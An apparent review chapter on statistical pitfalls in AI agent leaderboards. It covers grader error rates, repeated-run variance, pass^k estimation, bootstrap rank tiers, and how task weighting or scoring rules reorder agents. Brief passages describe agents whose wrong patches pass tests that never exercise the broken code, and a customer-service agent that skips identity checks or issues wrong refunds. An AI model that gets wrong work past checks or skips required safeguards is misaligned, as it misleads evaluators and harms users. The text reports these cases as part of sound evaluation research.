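Graders make two kinds of mistake. Let s be an agent's true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of its right results that the grader accepts, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of its wrong results that the grader accepts. The leaderboard then shows

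observed score = s · TPR + (1 − s) · FPR

The formula applies to people as well as programs. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses it for human reviewers whose labels other researchers would normally treat as correct.

If TPR and FPR are the same for two agents, the gap between their observed scores is

(TPR − FPR) · (s_A − s_B)

As long as the grader is more likely to accept a right result than a wrong one (TPR > FPR), the first factor is positive and the ranking is correct. The gap between the scores shrinks, however, so noise can more easily hide it. If TPR and FPR are equal, the scores contain no information about s, and if FPR is higher, the ranking is reversed.

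The ranking can reverse when the grader's error rates differ between agents. Suppose agent C has a true success rate of 0.50 and agent D has one of 0.55. The grader accepts every right result from both, but it also accepts 20% of C's wrong results and only 5% of D's. C's observed score is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.60, and D's is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.05, or about 0.57. C ranks higher, although D's true success rate is five points better. A false positive rate of about 15% would be enough for C to tie with D.

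Agents graded by the same program can have different FPRs because they make different mistakes. An agent whose wrong patches tend to break code that the tests never run will get more of those patches accepted than an agent whose wrong patches fail to fix the bug. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports a similar result from training experiments. When a grader wrongly rewarded a particular behaviour, the effect on a model depended mainly on how often the model already behaved that way and how compatible the behaviour was with correct answers.

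A grader that is too strict can also reorder agents. If it never accepts a wrong result, the observed score is s · TPR, which has the same form as a gated score. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time, but often in ways the grader does not recognise, might have a TPR of 0.85 and score 0.51. An agent that succeeds 55% of the time with more conventional solutions might have a TPR of 0.95 and score 0.52.

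Someone who knows the error rates can undo the damage by solving for s:

s = (observed score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This recovers 0.50 for C and 0.55 for D, but only if the auditor uses each agent's own FPR. If the auditor instead applies their average FPR of 12.5% to both, the corrected scores are 0.54 for C and 0.51 for D. This correction removes most of the inflation but still ranks the wrong agent first. An audit meant to correct a ranking therefore has to estimate the grader's errors separately for each agent.

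### Unequal effects and the gap between agents

All three kinds of reversal follow the same rule as unearned credit. A change of metric reverses two agents only if it raises the trailing agent's score, relative to the leader's, by more than the gap between them.

| Change of score | Gap before | Effect on each agent | Difference in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 to pass^4 | A leads by 0.10 | A −0.46, B 0 | 0.46 |
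| Pass rate to gated score | A leads by 0.10 | A −0.28, B −0.12 | 0.16 |
| True success rate to observed score | D leads by 0.05 | C +0.10, D +0.02 | 0.08 |

The overall size of a flaw is therefore a poor guide to whether a ranking is wrong. A grader that accepted 30% of wrong results from both C and D would add about 14 points to each score and leave D ahead. A grader that accepted 12% of C's wrong results and none of D's would add only 6 points to C's score, but would put C first.

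The rule also means that a large enough lead cannot be reversed. If an audit shows that false passes add between 2 and 10 points to every agent's score, two agents whose observed scores differ by more than 8 points must be in the right order, even if nobody knows how much each gained. The top agents on a leaderboard are often separated by much less than 8 points.

Averaging two scores can hide a reversal. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, compared small language models on multiple-choice science questions. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no solved examples in the prompt, and trailed it by 16.6 points with two. The average of the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and doesn't show that the order depends on the prompt. Li and Ni name a winner only if the same model is reliably ahead in every setting. By that standard, neither A nor B wins. A is the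 better choice for someone who can check its work and try again. B is the better choice for someone who can't, but who knows which tasks B can do.

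## Repeated-run experiments and reliability metrics

The comparison of A and B treated each agent's chance of success on every task as known. In practice, evaluators have to estimate it by running the agent on the same tasks repeatedly. They can also use these runs to measure how much luck affects a single-run score, and to check whether the agents that succeed most often are also the most consistent.

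### Ten runs of the same agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE (Qwen3-32B with further training on coding tasks) and the much larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE's developers used to train it. They also used two settings for temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word: the developers' recommended value and zero. Each of the 12 resulting configurations attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories.

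The best and worst of ten runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even though nothing changed between runs. The standard deviation of a single run's score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Scores varied even at a temperature of zero, where a model should in theory always pick the most likely next word and so repeat itself exactly. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how the server groups its requests, can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

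Suppose two agents both have the median standard deviation and their scores are normally distributed. A comparison of one run each then puts the worse agent first 32% of the time if the true gap on these tasks is 1 point, 17% if it is 2 points, 8% if it is 3 and 1% if it is 5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of d points at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / d²

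runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, where s is the standard deviation of one run. With s at 1.5, that means 9 runs for a gap of 2 points and 36 for a gap of 1 point, the same numbers that Bjarnason and colleagues give. For a gap of one task in 500, it would take about 880.

Some of the agents did change places, but mostly for other reasons. These are average scores over ten runs:

| Scaffold and temperature | Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE | Devstral-2 |
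|---|---|---|---|
| nano-agent, zero | 16.4% | 20.4% | 63.8% |
| R2E-Gym, zero | 22.3% | 19.2% | 35.4% |
| R2E-Gym, recommended | 23.9% | 34.4% | 34.9% |

In the bottom row, DeepSWE and Devstral are half a point apart, and comparing one run of each would put DeepSWE first about four times in ten. Luck is much less likely to change the order in the top row, where even DeepSWE's worst run (18.2%) beat Qwen's best (18.0%). In the middle row the order is reversed, and Qwen leads DeepSWE by 3.1 points. That is more than four standard errors, so further runs would be very unlikely to erase the lead. At the recommended temperatures, Devstral leads DeepSWE by 32 points on nano-agent and by almost nothing on R2E-Gym. For these models, the choice of scaffold and temperature affected the ranking far more than luck did.

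Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, and pass^5, the share solved all five times. DeepSWE on R2E-Gym passed 34.4% of runs, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral on nano-agent scored higher on all three measures, at 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. Agents with similar pass rates can still differ in pass@5. On R2E-Gym, Devstral at temperature zero had almost the same pass rate as DeepSWE at its recommended setting (35.4% against 34.4%), but its pass@5 was about 60%, seven points higher.

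### Where the runs diverge

To find out where the variation starts, Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task and looked for the first token (a word or part of a word) that differed. With DeepSWE on nano-agent, half of the pairs had diverged by the fifth token at the recommended temperature and by the 56th at temperature zero. Both points are around 1% or less of the way through a trajectory.

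Each token depends on the ones before it, so a small difference between runs can grow. In one example, Qwen at temperature zero had to add a method to a class in Django, a Python framework for websites. Two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens of reasoning, then one proposed to search for the class and the other to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code and solved the task.

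The example is a good illustration, but it covers only one task. Two runs can also word their reasoning differently and then make the same repair, so the first differing token marks only the earliest point where the outcomes could have diverged. The decisive mistake may come much later. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to produce more variation for this reason, but they did not test that.

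### Paired tests on desktop tasks

When the same tasks are run under two conditions, a comparison task by task says more than the difference between two averages. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this for their desktop agents on OSWorld, with three runs per task in each condition. Their first test, McNemar's, looks only at tasks that the agent solved in all three runs under one condition but not under the other. If b tasks became consistently solved and c stopped being so, the statistic is

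χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. A net gain of 20 tasks is significant if it consists of 30 gains and 10 losses (χ² = 10), but not if it consists of 70 gains and 50 losses (χ² = 3.3). Their second test, Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, uses the change in the number of successes on each task, so it also picks up an agent that goes from one success in three to two.

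Temperature zero again had mixed effects. Qwen consistently solved 20 fewer tasks, while OpenCUA solved 20 more and a third small model, UI-TARS, 19 more. All three changes were significant. With ordinary random sampling, Qwen had led the other two on both the pass rate and pass^3. At temperature zero it kept its lead on the pass rate but fell behind both on pass^3, not only behind OpenCUA as described earlier:

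| Agent at temperature zero | Pass rate | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 29.3% | 16.6% |
| UI-TARS | 29.0% | 20.5% |
| OpenCUA | 25.9% | 18.0% |

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used the tests only to compare two conditions for one model, so they give no significance level for this reversal. The published numbers allow a rough check. A loss of 20 tasks lowered Qwen's pass^3 by 5.6 points, so the 1.4-point gap between Qwen and OpenCUA is about five tasks. A net difference of five would pass McNemar's test only if the two agents disagreed on at most six tasks, which is hardly credible for two different models that each consistently solve about 60. UI-TARS leads Qwen by about 14 tasks, which might be significant, but their pass rates were nearly equal.

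Some of the inconsistency came from vague task instructions. An agent may interpret the same instruction in different reasonable ways across runs, while the grader accepts only one of them. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to spell out what the grader checked, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% and Claude's from 61.2% to 67.3%. Kimi's rise from 35.7% to 38.2% was not significant on McNemar's test, but its number of successes per task rose significantly on Wilcoxon's test.

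They then went back to the original instructions and let the agents retry up to five times, with a simulated user explaining what was wrong after each failure. Kimi reached a pass^3 of 63.4% and GPT-5 63.2%, although the two had started almost ten points apart. These scores are too high because the simulated user could see the grader's results, which no real customer can. But the scores suggest that a ranking by pass^k partly reflects how well agents guess what an ambiguous task requires.

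### Fourteen coding agents, three trials each

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, provide a larger comparison. Their benchmark has 284 tasks in which an agent has to answer questions about a codebase, write tests or reorganise code without changing what it does. They tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold, some in the model developer's own product and some in a minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. Seven of them show the pattern:

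| Agent | pass@1 | pass^3 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (Codex) | 43.5% | 29.2% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 41.9% | 29.2% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 (mini-SWE-agent) | 38.9% | 27.1% | 70% |
| GPT 5.4 (mini-SWE-agent) | 38.0% | 28.9% | 76% |
| Opus 4.6 (Claude Code) | 34.9% | 22.9% | 66% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Claude Code) | 31.6% | 14.4% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Gemini CLI) | 25.2% | 13.9% | 55% |

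Scores were two to three times higher on pass@3 than on pass^3. Yet of the 91 pairs among the 14 agents, only one changed order between pass@1 and pass^3, and one became a tie. In the pair that changed order, both models ran on mini-SWE-agent. Opus 4.7 led GPT 5.4 by less than a point on pass@1, where each score had a margin of error of more than three points, and GPT 5.4 led by five tasks on pass^3.

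The gaps between models changed more than their order between pass@1 and pass^3. Sonnet 4.6 was 3.3 points behind Opus 4.6 on pass@1 and 8.5 points behind on pass^3, while its lead over Gemini almost disappeared. The ranking alone wouldn't show someone choosing between Sonnet and Gemini for unattended work that the two are nearly tied on pass^3.

A little of the drop may come from inconsistent grading. A language model marks each answer against a checklist, and an answer passes only if it satisfies every mandatory item. When Raghavendra and colleagues had 30 answers marked five times each, all five marks agreed on 99.2% of the 510 checklist items. The marks differed on about four items, and if each was in a different answer, as many as four of the 30 answers could have passed on one marking and failed on another.

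### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

If an agent succeeds in c of n runs at a task, there are two obvious ways to estimate its pass^k. One is to raise the observed success rate to the kth power, (c/n)ᵏ. The other, which Yao and colleagues use, is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. It is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded.

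With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 8, the first method gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The second gives 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten avoids both failures.

The second estimator is right on average, even though it looks too harsh. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 80%, which makes its true pass^8 16.8%. If an evaluator repeated the ten-run experiment many times, the agent would succeed in all ten runs 10.7% of the time (estimate 100%), in nine runs 26.8% of the time (estimate 20%) and in eight runs 30.2% of the time (estimate 2.2%). With fewer successes the estimate is zero. Weighted by how often they occur, these estimates average 16.8%. The first estimator averages 28.7%, because raising the observed success rate to the eighth power inflates the estimate after lucky results more than it lowers it after unlucky ones.

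Adding more tasks does not remove that bias, which can reverse a ranking. For example, one agent might have a 0.8 probability of solving each task on any run, while another always solves 20% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The second agent has the higher pass^8, at 20% against 16.8%. With ten runs per task, however, the first method would on average report 28.7% for the first agent and 20% for the second. The combinatorial estimator's average results would put them in the correct order.

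The combinatorial estimate is right on average but imprecise for a single task, where its standard deviation is 30 points in this example. Eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from 44% to 97%, and therefore with a pass^8 from 0.2% to 82%. The average over 500 such tasks has a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. The estimator also needs at least k runs, and it assumes that the runs are independent and the agent stays the same, which may not hold if a developer updates the model partway through.

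The drop from 97% to 34% often cited in discussions of agent reliability was calculated rather than measured. It assumes an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task, which gives a pass@3 of 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, and a pass^3 of 0.7³, or 34%. Real agents succeed much more often on some tasks than on others, which makes the drop smaller. On OSWorld, for example, Claude had a pass rate of 70.2% and a pass^3 of 61.2%.

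### The wrong n

*Beyond Pass@k: Measuring Reliability and Security of Agentic Code Generation* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder mistake. The formula for pass@k needs n complete attempts at a task, but one implementation uses the number of unit tests in a single attempt as n. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, although it failed the task. The paper is unrelated to Dragoi and colleagues' paper of nearly the same name.

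Jiang and colleagues simulated three agents with eight attempts at each of ten tasks. The faulty calculation gave scores of 0.975, 0.965 and 0.959, while the correct one gave 0.125, 0 and 0. No agent overtook another after the correction, but the second and third were now tied. The first agent leads by only 2 successes in 80 attempts, since one success in eight gives a task a pass@5 of 0.625, and two such tasks out of ten give an average of 0.125. They call the corrected score "reliability@k", but it is ordinary pass@k, so the simulation doesn't show whether a consistency score would reorder agents.

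In the test with real models, two of the three "agents" were the same Claude model with different names in the instructions, and they scored 0.988 and 0.793. That gap amounts to about two of the ten tasks, but it would be enough to separate two entries on a leaderboard.

### Run noise and task differences

Milletarì and Kundu put both kinds of uncertainty into one formula. Let M be the number of tasks and N the number of runs per task. As before, σ² is the variance of the agent's success probability from task to task. Let v be the average over tasks of p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single result when the task is fixed. The variance of the benchmark score is then

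(σ² + v/N) / M

More runs reduce only the second term. When the tasks represent a larger population, the first term remains however often the agent repeats them. σ² drops out if the evaluator cares only about these particular tasks, and enough runs will then give a precise score.

DeepSWE on R2E-Gym, for example, has a pass rate of 34.4% and a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, so v and σ² are both about 0.11. A single run therefore has a standard error of 2.1 points as an estimate of performance on tasks of this kind. Averaging ten runs reduces the error to 1.6 points, but no number of runs on the same tasks would reduce it below 1.5. *SWE Atlas* gives GPT 5.4 a margin of ±3.3 points by treating its 852 trials as independent. If the three trials of each task always had the same result, the correct margin for new tasks would be ±5.8 points. The trials agree only some of the time,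 so the correct margin is between ±3.3 and ±5.8.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose that evaluators report the intraclass correlation alongside the score. In this notation it is σ² / (σ² + v), the share of the variation in individual results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 for agent A, which has the same chance of success on every task, 1 for agent B, which always repeats its result, and about 0.5 for DeepSWE. Readers can use it to judge how far to trust a single run, but it would be a poor way to rank agents, because an agent that always solves the same 5% of tasks and always fails the rest also gets a 1.

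### Reliability profiles

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define reliability more broadly, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide it into four dimensions and measure these with twelve metrics. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after excluding 24 with errors.

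| Dimension | What they did | Main calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Average of three scores, for outcomes, actions and resources |
| Robustness | Injected tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Pass rate under the disturbance divided by the normal pass rate, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was | 1 − average of (confidence − result)² |
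| Safety | Had a language model look for violations in the trajectories | 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity) |

The overall score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average would hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

The outcome part of consistency is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so an agent that can't do any of the tasks is perfectly consistent by this measure. The action part depends on how much two runs differ in how often the agent used each type of action, and on how many changes it would take to turn one sequence of actions into the other. The resource part falls as cost, time and the number of calls vary more between runs.

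Reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy. Over the two years it improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The dimensions of reliability did not all improve together. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, and the most recent ones broke fewer rules. Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well but varied in how well they handled reworded instructions. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, which tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order.

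The improvement on τ-bench calls for some caution. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its predictability score is exactly its pass rate, so it appears more reliable whenever it becomes more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues found that all the agents were severely overconfident on τ-bench, so some of the gain there may only reflect higher accuracy. With 26 tasks, each task is also worth almost 4 points.

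They compare trends and do not test whether reliability ranks the models differently from accuracy. Their closest result is that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. But a weak model can also be consistent by failing the same tasks every time, which they mention as a likely reason why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. The result is therefore poor evidence that the lower-ranked agents are better. pass^k avoids this problem because a task that the agent always fails adds nothing to the score.

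### Repeating a bad method

Repeated runs do not expose a weak method that works reliably or a wrong patch that always passes the tests. Measuring the consistency of actions doesn't help either, because it only compares an agent's runs with each other. A customer-service agent that asks only for a name before opening an account might even score higher than one that checks the caller's identity, because it skips a step that could vary between runs.

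Only the safety dimension would catch that agent. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o check the τ-bench trajectories for violations such as skipped identity checks, though the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-4o can find such a violation in a single trajectory, without repeated runs, but Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that its judgments can be wrong.

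## Statistical re-analysis of published rankings

Repeated runs are expensive, and many leaderboards record only one run per task. Some researchers have instead used published leaderboard results to examine how strongly they support the ranking, without rerunning any agents. They start from a table, usually of 1s and 0s, with a row for each task and a column for each leaderboard entry. Anyone can use this table to recompute the ranking with a different sample of tasks, different weights or a different scoring rule.

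### Resampling the tasks

Xu and colleagues use such tables to estimate how much the winner's curse adds to the top score. Their method, the m-out-of-N bootstrap, builds thousands of smaller leaderboards out of the real one. For SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and N = 500 tasks, it works like this:

1. Draw m = 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep every entry's result on each of them. (268 is 500 to the power 0.9, rounded down.)
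2. Score and rank all the entries on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the entry that came first, and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Do this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by √(m/N), which is 0.73.

The real winner's true pass rate is unknown, but within a resample, an entry's score on all 500 tasks can serve as its true pass rate. Suppose the third-place entry, which solved 78.8% of the 500 tasks, comes first in a resample of 268 tasks by solving 218 of them, or 81.3%. Its excess is then 2.5 points. The last step scales down the average excess because a score on 268 tasks is noisier than a score on 500.

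Each resample draws fewer than the full 500 tasks. Some of the gap between two entries on the real leaderboard is luck, but resampling all 500 tasks counts the whole gap as skill, so the entry that was lucky the first time wins too many of the resamples and the estimated excess is too small. With fewer tasks, chance is larger relative to those gaps, and closely matched entries change places more often. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the smaller resamples removed about 85% of the winner's inflation, while full-sized ones removed 68%.

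The estimated inflation is 1.12 points for first position and about 0.68 for second. Two entries share the lead at 79.2%, so the average, the 0.90 points mentioned earlier, is subtracted from each, giving an adjusted score of 78.3%. The correction depends only on position, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular agent was lucky.

The estimated correction also depends somewhat on m, the number of tasks drawn. Xu and colleagues fixed the exponent that sets m at 0.9 before looking at the results. Lowering it to 0.4, which means drawing only 12 tasks, raises the estimate for first position to 1.91 points. Of the six exponents they tried on the real leaderboards, 0.9 gives the smallest correction.

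### Rank intervals and tiers

The same resamples show how often each entry finishes in each position. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders finish first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples. The third entry, two tasks behind, finishes first in 26.4%.

Xu and colleagues summarise these frequencies as rank intervals. An 80% interval leaves out roughly the best 10% and the worst 10% of an entry's finishing positions. This interval runs from 1st to 6th for both leaders, from 1st to 7th for the third entry, and from 5th to 21st for the two entries tied at ninth.

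They then group the entries into tiers. Starting from the top, they add entries to the first tier as long as all its members' intervals share at least one position. An entry that breaks that condition starts the next tier. This rule prevents a chain of overlaps from joining two entries whose intervals are far apart. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier has 13 entries, all of which could plausibly rank sixth, and the whole leaderboard has 15 tiers.

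The top tier's size of 13 depends partly on the interval level chosen. It grows to 24 entries with 95% intervals and to 29 with 99% intervals. Agents in the same tier may still differ in ability, but these 500 tasks don't separate them well enough to show it.

Xu and colleagues propose that leaderboards publish all of this next to the raw ranking, in a format they call RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report). They applied it to 14 benchmarks, including tests of agents such as τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

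| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjusted | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 4 |
| τ²-bench airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| τ²-bench retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 82.0% | 5 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |

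Across all 14 rankings, the correction for first place ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeds one point on seven. The largest correction is for a set of 50 instruction-following tasks. Twelve rankings have more than one entry in the top tier. Adding tasks would reduce the inflation, but slowly. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the expected inflation in the winner's score to half a point, and 63,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point.

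They also look back at the records set on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. The top score rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of the increases were smaller than the 0.90 points of inflation, which means a gain of four tasks or fewer on the 500-task benchmark. This comparison is a useful warning, but it does not test those seven records, because the inflation estimate comes from the February 2026 leaderboard rather than the leaderboard at the time of each record. Each earlier record was also an inflated winning score, so some of the inflation cancels when one record is subtracted from another. A direct test would compare the old and new leaders task by task.

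### How well the correction works

To test the correction, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They used one half to rank the entries and calculate the corrections, then rescored the entries on the other half. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's scores on the two halves differed by 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 points afterwards. For entries in second to fifth place, the correction removed about half of the error.

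The results for single positions are less consistent. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the average error for first place from 1.96 points to 0.18. For second place, it turned an overstatement of 0.66 points into an understatement of 0.72. On the instruction-following tasks, it left 3.2 of the winner's 7.8 points of inflation.

The correction also does not remove ordinary noise. In the simulations, where the true pass rates are known, it cut the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error (root mean square) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. An adjusted score of 78.3% is therefore less biased than the unadjusted 79.2%, but not much more precise.

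When one agent is clearly better, the method overstates the uncertainty about which is better. Xu and colleagues simulated two agents with true pass rates of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. The winner's score was inflated by less than 0.01 points, but the average correction was 0.18 points. The better agent would win about 99.9% of the time on a new set of 500 tasks, but it won only 96.9% of the resamples, because resampling adds noise to a score that already contains some. RULER's intervals are therefore likely to be somewhat too wide, and its tiers too large, when the entries really differ.

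The proof behind the method, like the formula for the winner's inflation, assumes that tasks are independent and that entries fall into groups of equal skill. Xu and colleagues present the equal groups as an idealisation of entries that are very close. The independence of the tasks is more doubtful, because SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from only 12 repositories, and an agent that copes well with one repository may do well on all of its tasks. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from a repository vary together, the correction for first position hardly changed (1.16 points instead of 1.12), but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4, and the third entry now took first place most often, in 34% of draws. They treat this as a stress test, since 12 repositories are too few for a reliable calculation.

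Separating the luck of the run from the luck of the task sample requires repeated runs of each task, because resampling can't distinguish the two when each task was run only once.

### Weighting the tasks differently

A ranking also depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, recalculated the scores of 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions so that each of the 12 repositories counted equally. Some submissions moved by as much as 12 points. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code rose from third to first with 78.0%, while one of the two official leaders scored 76.8%.

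That reversal is far from certain, since the 95% interval around each score is about 14 points wide. Huang has a procedure for deciding what such a comparison supports. It checks for problems in a fixed order and reports the earliest one it finds:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | One agent has no results on some of the tasks that should count |
| Verifier-sensitive | Expert graders and automatic graders choose different winners |
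| Underpowered | The interval for the difference includes zero, or the difference is below 2 points |
| Target-sensitive | The new weights reverse the winner, or clearly change the gap by more than 2 points |
| Stable | None of these applies |

Among the 45 pairs formed by the ten highest submissions, Huang found 5 stable, 1 target-sensitive and 39 underpowered. With intervals wide enough to cover all 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner. Close pairs on this leaderboard are therefore much more often unresolved than reversed.

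Two of Huang's choices increase the number of unresolved pairs. Equal weighting makes the scores noisier, because a repository with few tasks counts as much as one with many. An ordinary pass rate of 79% on 500 tasks has a 95% interval about 7 points wide, half the width of Huang's. The 2-point margin also means that a smaller lead would count as "underpowered" even if the benchmark had a million tasks. That margin is sensible for a buyer who wouldn't switch agents for one point, but testing for a 2-point lead is different from testing which agent is better.

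Huang also calculates how far the mix of tasks would have to change before a lead disappears. Suppose an agent leads by 1 point overall, leads by 10 points on one repository and trails by 10 on another. Moving 5% of the total weight from the first repository to the second would erase the overall lead. An agent that leads on every repository stays ahead under any weighting.

On τ²-bench, Huang could compare only four systems across the airline, retail and telecom tasks, and all six pairwise comparisons were underpowered. The benchmark's mode and the weight given to cost mattered more. OpenAI's o4-mini passed between 42% and 99% of the telecom tasks, depending on which of four modes the benchmark ran in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate of the four systems, but o4-mini is the better choice for anyone willing to give up more than about 5 percentage points of success to save a dollar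 per task.

### Changing the scoring rule

When tasks have more than two possible results, somebody has to decide how to combine them, and this choice can affect the order more than resampling does. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, studied two benchmarks in which agents try to make existing software run faster. GSO, with 102 tasks, counts the share of tasks on which the agent's patch is correct and at least as fast as an expert's. SWE-fficiency, with 498 tasks, divides the speedup from the agent's patch by the speedup from the expert's. It then takes the harmonic mean of these ratios:

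score = N / Σ 1/max(ratio, 0.001)

A harmonic mean gives great weight to very low values. An agent that matches the expert on every task scores 1. If it matches the expert on 497 tasks and gets the minimum ratio of 0.001 on one other, the reciprocals of its ratios sum to 1,497 and its score is 498/1,497, or 0.33. A second such failure reduces the score to 0.20.

Real scores depend on a few bad tasks in the same way. For each of the eight submissions that appear on both leaderboards, the worst ten tasks account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum. Claude Opus 4.5 leads the table even though a single task accounts for a third of its sum.

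Chen and colleagues recalculated the SWE-fficiency scores from the same patches with a minimum ratio of 0.5, so that one disastrous task adds only 2 to the sum. Six of the eight submissions changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs changed order:

| Model | Rank on GSO | Rank on SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency rank with the penalty capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
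| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The cap also brings the order closer to GSO's. With it, the two leaderboards disagree on 3 of the 28 pairs, down from 9. All 3 involve Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.

Chen and colleagues do not argue that 0.5 is the right minimum. A company that would lose a great deal from one severe slowdown might prefer the harsher rule. But ten of the 498 tasks would then largely determine its ranking of agents, so the ranking could easily change with a new set of tasks.

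The expert patches used as a reference also gave inconsistent results when Chen and colleagues reran them on four types of cloud machine. The patch met the benchmark's own standard in every rerun for 411 of the 498 SWE-fficiency tasks, but for only 39 of the 102 GSO tasks.

A similar problem affected prize places in a contest for industrial maintenance agents. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) explain in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* that the organisers combined scores for planning and execution, weighted at 40% and 60%. Each score combined results on public and hidden tasks with a measure of textual similarity. The similarity measure was supposed to count for 10%, but it ran from 0 to 1 while the other parts ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped first and second place, as would weighting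 planning and execution equally. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of these two choices, and the official winner came first in 44% of them.

The margin of victory was 0.23 points. Each phase had only 11 tasks, so completing one more hidden execution task would have added about 1.6 points to a team's final score, seven times the margin. The scores were too close for either the scoring formula or the tasks to establish which team was better.

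### Publishing bands instead of ranks

Leaderboard designers can show this uncertainty on the leaderboard itself. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes one way to do this in a live arena for computer-use agents. A user submits a task, two agents carry it out at the same time on identical desktops, and a person who doesn't know which agent is which chooses the better result. The arena turns these votes into ratings. As in chess, the probability that one agent beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings.

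To calculate a rank band, the arena draws a plausible rating for every agent from a normal distribution around its estimate, and ranks the agents by the drawn ratings. It repeats this many times and publishes the range of positions that covers 95% of the draws, along with the share of draws in which the agent came first. Kovuru and Jannu work through an invented example with five agents and 211 votes:

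| Agent | Rating | 95% rank band | Share of draws in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1140 | 1 to 2 | 97.3% |
| B | 1050 | 1 to 3 | 2.7% |
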